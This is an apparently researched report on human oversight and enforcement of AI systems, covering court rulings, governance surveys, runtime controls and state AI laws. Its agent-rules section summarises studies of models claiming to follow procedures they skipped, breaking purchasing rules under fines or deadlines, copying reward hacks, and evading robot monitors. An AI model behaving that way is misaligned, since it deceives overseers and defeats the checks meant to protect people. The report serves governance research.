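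Green proposes moving the burden of proof to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice and provide evidence that its form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review both. Walter (2023) reached a similar conclusion about the draft AI Act, arguing that human overseers should be used only where they are proven to prevent harm in the case at hand.

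In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for an accident even when they had only limited control over what the system did. Elish compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

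In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about *automation complacency*, the loss of attention that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Some of the blame on the driver was fair, because the driver had a duty to watch the road and could have braked. But Uber had given one person, without enough support, a task that people are known to do badly.

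### When courts look behind the reviewer

European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. An organisation could try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends, but two court rulings from 2023 make that harder.

In April, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that this review had been much more than symbolic and treated the deactivations as automated decisions.

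In December, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because the banks that bought its scores decided whether to lend. The referring German court had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender could say a person had made the decision, the scoring company could say it had made none, and the applicant would have no effective protection.

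Both courts looked at how much human review affected the outcome, which is close to asking whether the reviewer constrained the system. New York's hiring law is easier to avoid, because an employer only has to give the software's score less weight. But the European rulings leave many cases unclear. An employee who overturns one recommendation in 30 might be reviewing a good system carefully or a bad one carelessly. To tell which, a court would need to know what the employee saw, how long each review took and which recommendations were wrong, and the organisation holds most of those records.

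### Committees and compliance teams

Some faults are invisible to anyone who reviews one case at a time. A loan officer who sees a single refusal cannot tell that the software refuses applicants from one district far more often than those from another. Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of oversight. One person checks individual outputs, developers watch for patterns across many of them, and compliance staff make sure the organisation meets its legal duties. The developers and compliance staff need both the data that show what is wrong with the system and the power to change it.

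Many people assigned to oversee an AI system cannot change what it does. In *Are Tech Leaders Prioritising AI Speed Over Safety?*, Quinn reports on a poll of 500 technology leaders for the accounting and consulting firm EY. Only half of the firms in the poll let their ethics and governance leaders halt an unsafe AI project. EY (2026) also reported that 52% of AI projects run by individual departments had no formal approval or oversight, so no governance leader had been asked about them.

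Compliance units in the German public sector have more authority but use it only at certain moments. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six officials from six federal, state and municipal agencies. Separate units for matters such as data protection and cybersecurity could veto a project when its team asked for approval, for example to start the project, use a new type of data or add a feature. After approval, the agencies did not generally treat governance as a continuing task.

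This arrangement suits software that stays the same between approvals. An AI agent may take thousands of actions in that time, some in combinations nobody considered when approving it. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the departments using an agent must do more of the oversight themselves, with some central coordination. Interviewees said those departments were already short of time and digital skills, and often saw supervising imperfect tools as another burden.

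The vetoes did affect what agencies built. Some officials described relations with compliance units as adversarial and reported "self-censorship", meaning that teams reduced a project's scope before showing it to the unit. This is real constraint if the test is whether a system would have been different without the measure, although it would not appear in records of vetoes. It may not be useful, because a team that expects a difficult review may drop a harmless feature because it is hard to explain and keep a risky one that looks routine.

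Six interviews cannot show how common any of this is, and all six officials had taken an AI course that one of the researchers coordinated. Their accounts partly fit Frimpong's untested hypothesis that more governance reduces control, because several units each held part of the authority but none monitored the system in use.

### What developers do with a legal duty

Compliance staff also depend on developers to turn legal duties into software. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) examines this dependence at a German AI start-up. In November 2025, eight members of its development team spent 90 minutes discussing 14 requirements drawn from the AI Act. The company's products were not high-risk, but its managers wanted to prepare.

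The developers welcomed the requirement for automatic logging, because they already wanted better records for tracing errors that customers reported. They found that they already met some other requirements, such as telling users that they were dealing with an AI. But they saw technical documentation and formal risk management as a lot of work for little benefit, and described the value of documentation beyond compliance as "negligible". According to Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, the team took requirements seriously if they helped users or developers, and tended to see those that mainly helped auditors as box-ticking.

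Only the first kind of duty clearly led to new work that improved the product, and the team wanted to do that work anyway. Because of the law, the team may have done it sooner or in a more structured way. Superficial compliance was most likely where the team saw no benefit for itself and had only the law as a reason to act. This is a problem for regulators, who need evidence from companies because they cannot rely on every developer's good intentions.

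Human oversight was among the duties the team thought it already met, because users reviewed the AI's work and the product took no actions on its own. The team planned to start by documenting this design with screenshots and workflow diagrams, and to add warnings about automation bias. Screenshots can prove that a review button exists but not how often users notice an error before pressing it.

Jarvers was the start-up's AI governance officer as well as a researcher, so the participants were discussing a colleague's work in front of that colleague. An outside facilitator took separate notes, which helps a little. Several participants left with a better opinion of regulation, but seven of the eight agreed that governance competed with product quality for time and resources.

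The wider literature suggests that this competition is common, but contains less evidence about how it ends. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often lacked organisational support, but only three of the 161 studies they reviewed used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia. They want regulators to put substantive accountability ahead of procedural compliance, and researchers to test governance tools inside real organisations over long periods.

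### How often do companies bypass their own governance?

In September 2026, EY (2026) published a survey of senior AI executives that offers a rough answer. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that 47% of AI decision-makers knew that their organisation had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster.

*EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) covered 202 decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. Of these, 98% said their company had a formal AI governance policy, 47% reported a known bypass, and 26% said they could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems. It is unclear whether the 47% is a share of all respondents or only of the 91% whose companies were testing or using agents. Either way, at least 40% of the companies had both a formal policy and a known bypass, which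 is policy–practice decoupling on a large scale.

The figure could overstate or understate the problem. One rushed approval in one department counts as a bypass, just as routine evasion does, but executives can report only the bypasses they know about, and some may prefer not to admit to them. With 202 respondents, sampling error alone could move the result by about seven percentage points either way, even if EY had chosen the companies at random.

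Jackson and McLain (2026), in *AI governance has entered its next phase*, present the survey's findings for EY, which also sells assurance reviews. McLain is a deputy leader of the firm's AI assurance work. They report that formal assurance reviews uncovered problems at 92% of the companies that used them, and Neely adds that these reviews changed decisions about deployment. If Neely is right, that is a good sign for internal review, because a changed decision is much better evidence of control than a completed form. But "problems" can range from a missing signature to a dangerous fault, and a firm that sells reviews has an incentive to count both.

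### When oversight works

Reviewers sometimes correct a machine. The Parliament Magazine describes people who took control of self-driving cars in dangerous situations and child welfare experts in the UK who corrected an algorithm's erroneous advice. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that the workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

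This pattern was missing from the Joint Research Centre's experiment, where good and bad advice had the same influence. The call workers had their own evidence about each case, which probably explains much of the difference. They knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records, while the professionals in the experiment saw the same few characteristics that the AI had used. A person who has only the AI's information can disagree with its judgement but is unlikely to discover that its facts are wrong.

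How an organisation arranges its teams may also matter. Some of the German officials had worked in groups where compliance experts joined the project team from the start, and they reported smoother governance and more successful projects. But agencies may use such groups mainly for projects with better staff and more support, which could also explain these results.

None of this evidence shows that oversight will work in a new setting, so an organisation would have to test its own reviewers. The benefits agency could adapt Anthropic's experiment by slipping 50 claims it knows are legitimate, marked as fraud, into the caseworker's queue each month and counting how many she clears. If she clears 30, her detection rate is 60%, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be from about 45% to 75%. The agency should also include genuine frauds, because otherwise a caseworker who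 cleared every claim would get a perfect score.

The agency could then change one condition at a time and see whether her detection rate rises. It could halve her caseload, show her the claimant's file before the software's score, or stop requiring a page of justification for each objection. If no change raises the rate enough, the agency would have good reason to stop relying on her as a safeguard and either fix the software or stop using it.

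Such a test covers only whether she notices an error. To find out whether she can get it corrected, the agency would have to follow some of her objections to the end and record how many restored the payment and how many days the claimants waited for the money.

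## Do written rules control what an AI agent does?

People cannot carefully approve every action an AI agent takes, so organisations also use rules that work without a person present. They can write a rule into the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow it, or they can put a runtime control between the agent and its tools.

An agent acts through *tool calls*, which are requests to run a particular tool, such as "send email", with the details filled in. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a runtime control that checks each tool call against the organisation's rules before it runs. The control can allow the call, block it, or hold it until a person approves, and it records every decision.

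*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses a refund policy to compare written rules with rules enforced by software. A customer service agent must open a ticket and go through an extension and a service credit before it refunds anyone. In one version, the agent receives this policy only as text, so compliance depends on the model. In the other, software also blocks the refund tool until the earlier steps have happened. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a control of the same type that also tells the agent which step it missed, so that it can go back and complete it.

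### Agreeing to a procedure and then skipping it

In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) ran 2,031 sessions to test whether models follow instructions about how to do a task. In the main experiment, six models had to check 50 files, which they could open one at a time or process all at once with a tool. Shin compared what each model wrote with the log of its tool calls. With the plainest wording of the instruction to open files individually, no model did so in any of 60 sessions. In at least 90% of those sessions, including all ten with Claude Sonnet 4, the model said it would follow the procedure.

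Compliance varied greatly between tasks:

| What the model had to do | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Read each file individually | 0% |
| Find and mask personal data before analysing it | 4% |
| Read three sources individually and compare them before giving a verdict | 20% |
| Report on each file before opening the next | 63% |
| Record a reason for each decision | 97% |

Shin's explanation is that developers train models on people's ratings of written answers. Recorded reasons make an answer look better, but a rater cannot see whether the model opened each file. This is plausible, though most of the experiments varied the task and the wording rather than the training. Developers now also train many agents on whether their actions succeed, but this may not reward following a procedure either.

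The 0% compliance rate probably overstates how disobedient the models were. The paper gives the plainest wording of the instruction as "check these files", which does not obviously rule out a batch tool. Elsewhere it describes an instruction to open each file individually, so it is unclear how plainly Shin asked for this. When Shin explicitly banned batch reading, four of the six models complied at least 90% of the time, but Llama 3.3 complied only 10% of the time and GPT-4o still never did. In another experiment, a single correction partway through fixed all 30 sessions.

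Removing the batch tool raised average compliance across three models from 0% to 75%, though two models reached 100% and Llama only 24%. Taking away a tool is a simple form of runtime control, but it removes only one shortcut. The personal data task had no batch tool, and models still skipped the masking in 96% of sessions.

People who read only the models' answers could not tell what the models had done. Shin showed nine volunteers 15 sessions in which the model had complied, and most recognised none of them. AI judges did somewhat better, averaging 40–53% where guessing would give about 33%. Shin also offers a proof that no reader could reliably detect a gap between what a model says and what it does from text alone. The proof assumes that whatever the text fails to predict about a model's behaviour is statistically independent of the text, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.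 Even without the proof, an organisation that wants to know whether an agent followed a procedure should check the log of its tool calls rather than rely on the agent's own account.

All six of these models are now old. The benchmark *HANDBOOK.md* (July 2026) tests newer agents on tasks governed by a long written handbook. The leading model failed 63.8% of them. That was a 14-point improvement on June's best models, and developers have released stronger models since, so the failure rate may already be lower. The scoring is also strict, since an agent fails a task if it misses a single criterion.

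These agents' failures resemble Shin's results. The agents often ran a check that a rule required, then acted against its result. In nearly every failed run, the agent ended by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, and in many it cited the sections it had broken. *HANDBOOK.md* recommends turning written policies into hard controls outside the model for now, while continuing to measure how well models follow the text.

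### Fines, deadlines and other companies

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had each of twelve models act as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company chat and choose a supplier for toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 but had no environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, took longer to deliver and offered lower quality. In the strictest version, the legal department stated in a note that state rules required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The researchers ran each version 25 times per model.

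When the note gave a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the researchers added that the fine was $2,400 and an audit was unlikely, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4. The certified supplier cost $2,400 more, so if the chance of an audit was 10%, breaking the rule would save $2,400 for an expected fine of $240. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study in which parents collected their children late more often after daycare centres introduced a fine, apparently because the parents saw it as a price.

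Five of the twelve models still complied every time when the penalty was the small fine, so the paper's claim that penalty information substantially reduced compliance in all of them is too strong.

Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across the twelve models. These figures overstate how often the models broke rules. In a third of the conditions, the note explicitly allowed the agent to use any supplier, so choosing the cheapest broke no rule. In another third, the note stated that a regulation existed but didn't tell anyone to follow it. The differences between models are more informative than the absolute levels because all the models received the same notes.

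The agents' circumstances mattered as much as the wording. With a neutral note and a small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, and 92% when it was told that another company had been fined. Under an urgent deadline, every model complied 9% of the time or less. When the researchers added an instruction to follow all laws whatever the user asked, Qwen 3.5's compliance recovered to 100% under the same deadline, but the other eleven models reached only 0–45%. A company that tests its purchasing agent on routine orders could therefore get a reassuring result that does not hold when an order is urgent.

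Unlike the skipped steps in Shin's experiments, most of these violations were easy to see. The agent mentioned the regulation in 96% of the 6,743 answers that the researchers classified as violations. The answers also showed which supplier it chose, so any reader could check the choice. A runtime control could easily enforce this rule, regardless of deadlines, by looking up the supplier's certificate and blocking the order. But it would also block an order in a genuine emergency unless someone had written an exception.

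### When agents see each other cheat

Agents increasingly work in groups and read one another's output. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used 17 experiments and 20,111 agents to study what happens when an agent in a group breaks a written rule. Each agent had a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail, and the instructions forbade cheating to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code and accept the failure, or report the fault.

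Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated once the record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. The rule against cheating was the same in both cases.

Some agents cheated without an example to follow. When Vaid added a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had not seen the sentence. The tests were an automated control that rewarded what the written rule prohibited, and many agents followed the control.

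Catching cheats did not stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that could see those cheats in the record also cheated. Other agents may still learn a method from a rejected cheat, especially when honest code cannot pass. Teams might avoid this by keeping rejected work out of the shared record. A warning from an honest agent helped more and cut cheating from 54 in 84 to 18 in 84. The warning was much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat, when 82% of agents cheated despite it.

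In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the same networks moved to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task had a test that no honest answer could pass. The results therefore show that cheating can spread quickly, but not how often it does in ordinary work.

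### Giving one agent responsibility for safety

Agents in a team may also neglect a goal because none of them treats it as its own job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to build software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set goals of catching at least 95% of cases and keeping the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

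Neither single agents nor teams could meet both the safety goal and the cost goal. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice, and teams chose safety more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A model's results on its own, or in a team on another task, are therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

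The researchers tried several remedies on the sepsis task. Their estimates of the average improvement over an ordinary team were:

| Change | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| The manager writes a safety document for the team | 15 points |
| One programmer becomes safety lead and may change any file | 26 points |
| Both | 32 points |
| A single agent does all the work | 24 points |

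The document alone helped only modestly and unevenly. Neither peer review nor telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety reliably solved the rest of the problem. Programmers with narrow tasks rarely tested the finished software, so they did not discover how many patients it missed. Teams with a safety lead tested it more often and tried to fix the problems they found. The document seems to have worked by making the programmers more cautious; it did not increase testing.

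The safety lead's role was also only text in its instructions, so some written rules are stronger than others. An instruction that gives one agent a job and the authority to do it can work better than a statement of goals addressed to everyone. But Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and the two remedies were less consistent on the news task when used separately.

### Taking decisions away from the model

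de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, compared a written policy with software enforcement directly. Both work at the AI lab of the bank Santander. They invented 300 banking cases, and a model had to approve, conditionally approve, escalate, defer or decline each one and give a reason. In one set-up the model had only the written policy. In the other, software outside the model decided the clear-cut cases. It declined any case with a money-laundering flag and a risk score above 0.7, for example. Further software controlled which options the model could choose from and checked the quality of its reasons.

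Accuracy rose from 42% to 91%. The share of empty deferrals, which gave a human reviewer no useful information, fell from 27% to 7%, but this drop was not statistically significant because the model with only the written policy deferred so few cases. Deferrals written by the software also counted as perfect by design, which lowered the share, while about 41% of those the model wrote were still empty.

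The paper attributes the improvement to taking clear-cut decisions away from the model. This is consistent with the deferral results, but it cannot explain all of the gain in accuracy. The software decided 33% of the cases. Even if it got all of them right, the set-up must have got at least 86% of the remaining cases right to reach 91% overall. With only the written policy, the model could have got at most 63% of those remaining cases right. The other controls, or some other difference between the set-ups, must also have helped. The comparison also favours the software, because the answer key came from fixed rules that used the same risk score. The model, Llama 3.1, is several generations old.

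The researchers then removed some of the information from each case. Accuracy fell to 39% with the software controls and 33% without them. With the controls, only 9% of deferrals were empty, so the software still enforced well-explained deferrals even though most of the decisions were wrong.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

McCann's case for a single checkpoint rests on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. McCann uses it to argue that filters and monitors can never fully cover what a system can do. The argument runs as follows:

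1. Many agents write and run programs in general-purpose languages such as Python.
2. Whether a program obeys a policy depends on what it does, not on how its code looks.
3. Imagine a checker that can read any program and always say correctly whether it will obey the policy "never pay more than $5,000".
4. Take any program that makes no payments, and add a final instruction to pay $6,000. The new program breaks the policy only if the original program finishes running.
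5. The checker could therefore determine whether any such program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this.
6. The checker cannot exist.

Rice's theorem extends this result to every policy about a program's behaviour that some programs obey and others break. McCann concludes that tools that judge behaviour can only give approximate answers, however good they become.

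The theorem is correct, but it leaves more room for control than this conclusion suggests. It rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a checker could still block every program it cannot prove safe. Such a checker would never let a violation through, although it would also block some harmless programs. That could be a good tradeoff for a program that controls a power station.

A control can also check each action as an agent attempts it, without predicting what the program will do. If the limit is $5,000 and an agent tries to pay $6,000, software only has to compare the two numbers. An agent with 50 possible actions at each step has about 10^34 possible sequences of 20 steps, too many to check in advance, but checking each action as it is attempted takes only 20 checks. McCann's proposed checkpoint works this way. Rice's theorem does not apply to it because it checks the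 program's request for an action, not the program itself.

Another option is to restrict the programs. If a programming language has no loops and limits how long a program can run, software can determine what programs written in it will do. McCann accepts this and gives the example of a language for writing infrastructure policies. But agents can do less with such a language.

The remaining difficulties have little to do with Rice's theorem. A rule such as "do not mislead customers" is too vague for software to check exactly. The checkpoint must also keep a running total, or it would miss split payments like those the travel insurer's agent made. McCann concedes that most existing agents would need rebuilding, because their programs can already act directly. Speed seems to be less of a problem, since actions in a small test of McCann's system took about a quarter of a millisecond with or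 without the checks.

A control can also enforce the wrong policy exactly as written. If someone mistakenly enters a payment limit of $50,000 instead of $5,000, the checkpoint will approve a $40,000 payment every time. McCann reports 454 computer-checked theorems about this design, including a proof that every action passes through the checkpoint, but no such theorem could establish that $5,000 is the right limit.

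### A monitor that missed 38.7% of violations

An action that passes a check before it starts can become unacceptable while it runs. For a robot, this can happen within seconds if someone walks into the room. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested software that checks a robot's actions in advance and then monitors them as they happen. They ran 1,000 trials in a simulation of a robot arm on a moving base.

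The advance checks stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions, compared with 59.5% for a simpler set of fixed rules. The advance checks missed actions that were allowed in some settings but not in the robot's current one. Once an action was under way, the monitor missed 38.7% of violations. It did worst when a person came too close, detecting only 24.8% of those cases. Unsafe actions continued in 22.2% of cases with the monitor, compared with all cases under direct execution, which had no monitor.

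The researchers largely built the 38.7% into the simulation, so it does not estimate how often real robot monitors fail. They set the monitor's sensitivity for each environment, which determined its chance of detecting a violation. The setting was only 0.3 in the most permissive environment. The monitor also ignored people who came too close to the robot, except in environments designated for sharing with humans. At maximum sensitivity, it detected 96.4% of violations, and no unsafe action continued.

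Qin and colleagues say that higher sensitivity causes more false alarms, which is a reason to choose a lower setting. However, they do not report how many false alarms occurred at each setting, so their results cannot show which one is best. Real operators would face the same choice, and they may be tempted to set the sensitivity too low because false alarms interrupt work every day, while a missed violation may cause no harm for years.

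Stopping a robot can be dangerous too. Attempts to return it to a safe state succeeded only 53.3% of the time, partly because some actions cannot be undone. If the control software fails, the system halts everything, which the researchers acknowledge could cause failures in time-critical work. A robot that freezes while holding a heavy load above someone may be more dangerous than one that finishes putting the load down. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the robot should do when a control interrupts each action.

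## What happens when a rule is broken?

A runtime control can block a forbidden payment without threatening anyone. Laws and company policies usually can't stop a system directly, so they depend on what happens after someone breaks them. A breach leads to a change in the system only if five things happen:

1. *Someone detects the breach.* Hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI claims it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.
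2. *A public body has the power to act.* The attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.
3. *That body decides to act.* An agency may lack staff or expertise, or wait for complaints that never reach it, as New York City's did with its hiring law.
4. *The penalty costs more than compliance would have.* Otherwise, a company can treat it as a fee.
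5. *The company changes the system.* A developer fined for a missing safety report can publish the report, pay the fine and keep selling the same model.

### How California responded to two complaints

SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is, and only the state's Attorney General can seek one. A customer or campaign group that notices a broken promise can only complain. Employees have somewhat more power, because a whistleblower who suffers retaliation can ask a court for an order against the employer and for legal fees. Kumayama and colleagues note that the burden of proof then shifts to the employer.

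SB 53 may be weakest at detecting violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The advocacy group expected enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but those reports are exempt from public records laws, and the state will publish only anonymised yearly summaries. This confidentiality protects trade secrets and security but leaves outside groups with little to check except what companies choose to publish.

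*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes the law more favourably. It came out in November 2026, about a year after the law passed, and two people who worked on it have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the report, SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. But the report also concludes that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. Both accounts therefore suggest that California has so far trusted companies more than it has verified their claims.

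The Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks AI companies' promises, publicly accused OpenAI twice in 2026. In February, it objected to the missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. The Attorney General's office replied in general terms that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", according to Fortune (2026).

The September accusation was simpler, as Forlini (2026) describes in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its policy for complying with the law, commits it to assessing each new model for four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI should assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and each tier has its own safeguards. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without mentioning a tier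 in any of their safety reports. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had evaluated the models under its voluntary Preparedness Framework instead, but the Midas Project points out that this framework has no assessment for loss of control. The September complaint leaves less room for interpretation than the February one, because anyone can check whether a safety report lists a tier. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned tiers privately.

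California pursued the Hugging Face attack instead. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. His office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state laws (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta told an interviewer that his team was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

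On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI, but the front page of the lawsuit cites two older laws, not SB 53. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. The state may still be investigating the Midas Project's complaints. For now, both complaints seem to have stopped at the third step. Someone found a possible breach and the Attorney General had the power to act, but no public decision followed.

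### Is a $1 million fine enough?

Multiplying the size of a fine by the chance of having to pay it gives a simple estimate of how much it deters. Suppose a developer expects 50% of breaches to be discovered and the Attorney General to penalise 40% of those. The chance of a fine is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, so a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $200,000.

Now suppose that keeping a promise would delay a new model by a week, and that the delay would cost the company a tenth of a week's revenue. SB 53's heaviest duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue, so the smallest company with those duties would lose about $960,000:

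| Yearly revenue | Cost of a week's delay | Expected fine | Fine needed to match the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $0.96 million | $0.2 million | $4.8 million |
| $5 billion | $9.6 million | $0.2 million | $48 million |
| $50 billion | $96 million | $0.2 million | $480 million |

On these assumptions, even the smallest company would save nearly five times the expected fine by breaking its promise. Even if the largest company were certain to be fined, the fine would be only about 1% of the cost of the delay. The one-tenth figure is a guess, and the true cost could be lower if customers wait a week, or higher if they sign with a competitor.

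A penalty that grows with revenue avoids much of this problem. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. A 20% chance of paying it has an expected cost of $300 million, about three times the cost of the delay.

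The $1 million limit on fines is more adequate for duties that are cheap to meet. Assigning and publishing a risk tier should cost far less than $200,000 if the company has already tested the model, so a company that only weighed costs against fines would do it. Saving money is therefore a poor explanation for the missing tiers, and OpenAI may have believed that its existing reports were enough. The fine is least likely to work for expensive promises, such as holding back a model until its safeguards are ready.

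The calculation also omits several costs. A single lapse may count as several violations. Three releases without tiers could be three violations, with a maximum penalty of $3 million, or twelve violations if each of the four risks counts separately. Kumayama and colleagues also point out that California's law against false advertising may apply to a company's published framework, so a company that ignores its framework could face a second case over the same promise. It might also lose customers, especially banks and governments that need to justify their choice of supplier, though this loss is hard to estimate.

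Court orders could cost much more than fines. If a breach carried a 5% chance of a court order delaying a release by four weeks, the company with $50 billion in revenue would face an expected cost of about $19 million. This is nearly a hundred times the expected fine, even though the order is only a quarter as likely as the fine. SB 53 provides for fines when a developer breaks its framework, so such an order would probably have to come from another law.

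### What New York and Illinois add

New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026 to match California's SB 53 much more closely, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists a higher maximum fine in New York, $3 million for repeat violations. With the same 20% chance of a fine, the expected cost would be $600,000, which is still less than a week's delay would cost any company in the table.

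New York's regulators can also write detailed rules, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. This power could matter more than the larger fine, because if a developer found a gap in the law's wording, New York might be able to close it without passing another law.

An Illinois law, SB 315, addresses the problem of detecting violations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will be the first in the United States to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that these annual audits will check whether a company has followed its own standards.

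An auditor would have noticed the missing risk tiers, but the Midas Project noticed them without any special access. Audits should be more useful for checking promises about what happens inside a company. For example, if a framework promised constant monitoring of experimental models, an auditor could examine the records to see whether the monitoring took place. But a regulator would still have to be willing to act on an unfavourable audit.

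GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* treats the California, New York and Illinois laws as apparently coordinated. California's law provides transparency, New York's adds an oversight office and Illinois's adds audits. A developer that operates in all three states could then be audited in one and have the findings used in another. Whether this happens depends on how freely the states can share what they learn.

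The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compared the laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), by John Bailey. The paper argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That pace of change is a good reason to let companies choose their methods, but it doesn't justify a low maximum fine. A legislature could let developers choose their safeguards and still set penalties as a share of revenue.

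The federal government could also override all three laws. KPMG (2026) warns that some state AI laws may face challenges under a presidential executive order or the White House's national policy framework. Developers that expect an override may put less effort into complying even before a court rules.

### Which EU duties can anyone enforce?

The EU has larger penalties than any of these states, but it has postponed many of the duties they would enforce:

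| Duties under the AI Act | When they apply | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | Since February 2025; the ban on "nudification" apps starts in December 2026 | National authorities |
| Rules for general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | European Commission |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | National authorities |
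| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2028, postponed from August 2027 | National authorities |

An employer in Paris that uses badly tested hiring software today does not break the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, because those rules do not yet apply. A rejected applicant would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law.

The Commission has more power over general-purpose models. It can fine a provider, and it can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This could bring about the fifth step directly, since the company would have to change or remove the system, not just pay a fine. The power is new, and its effect will depend on how readily the Commission uses it.

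### Enforcement through older laws

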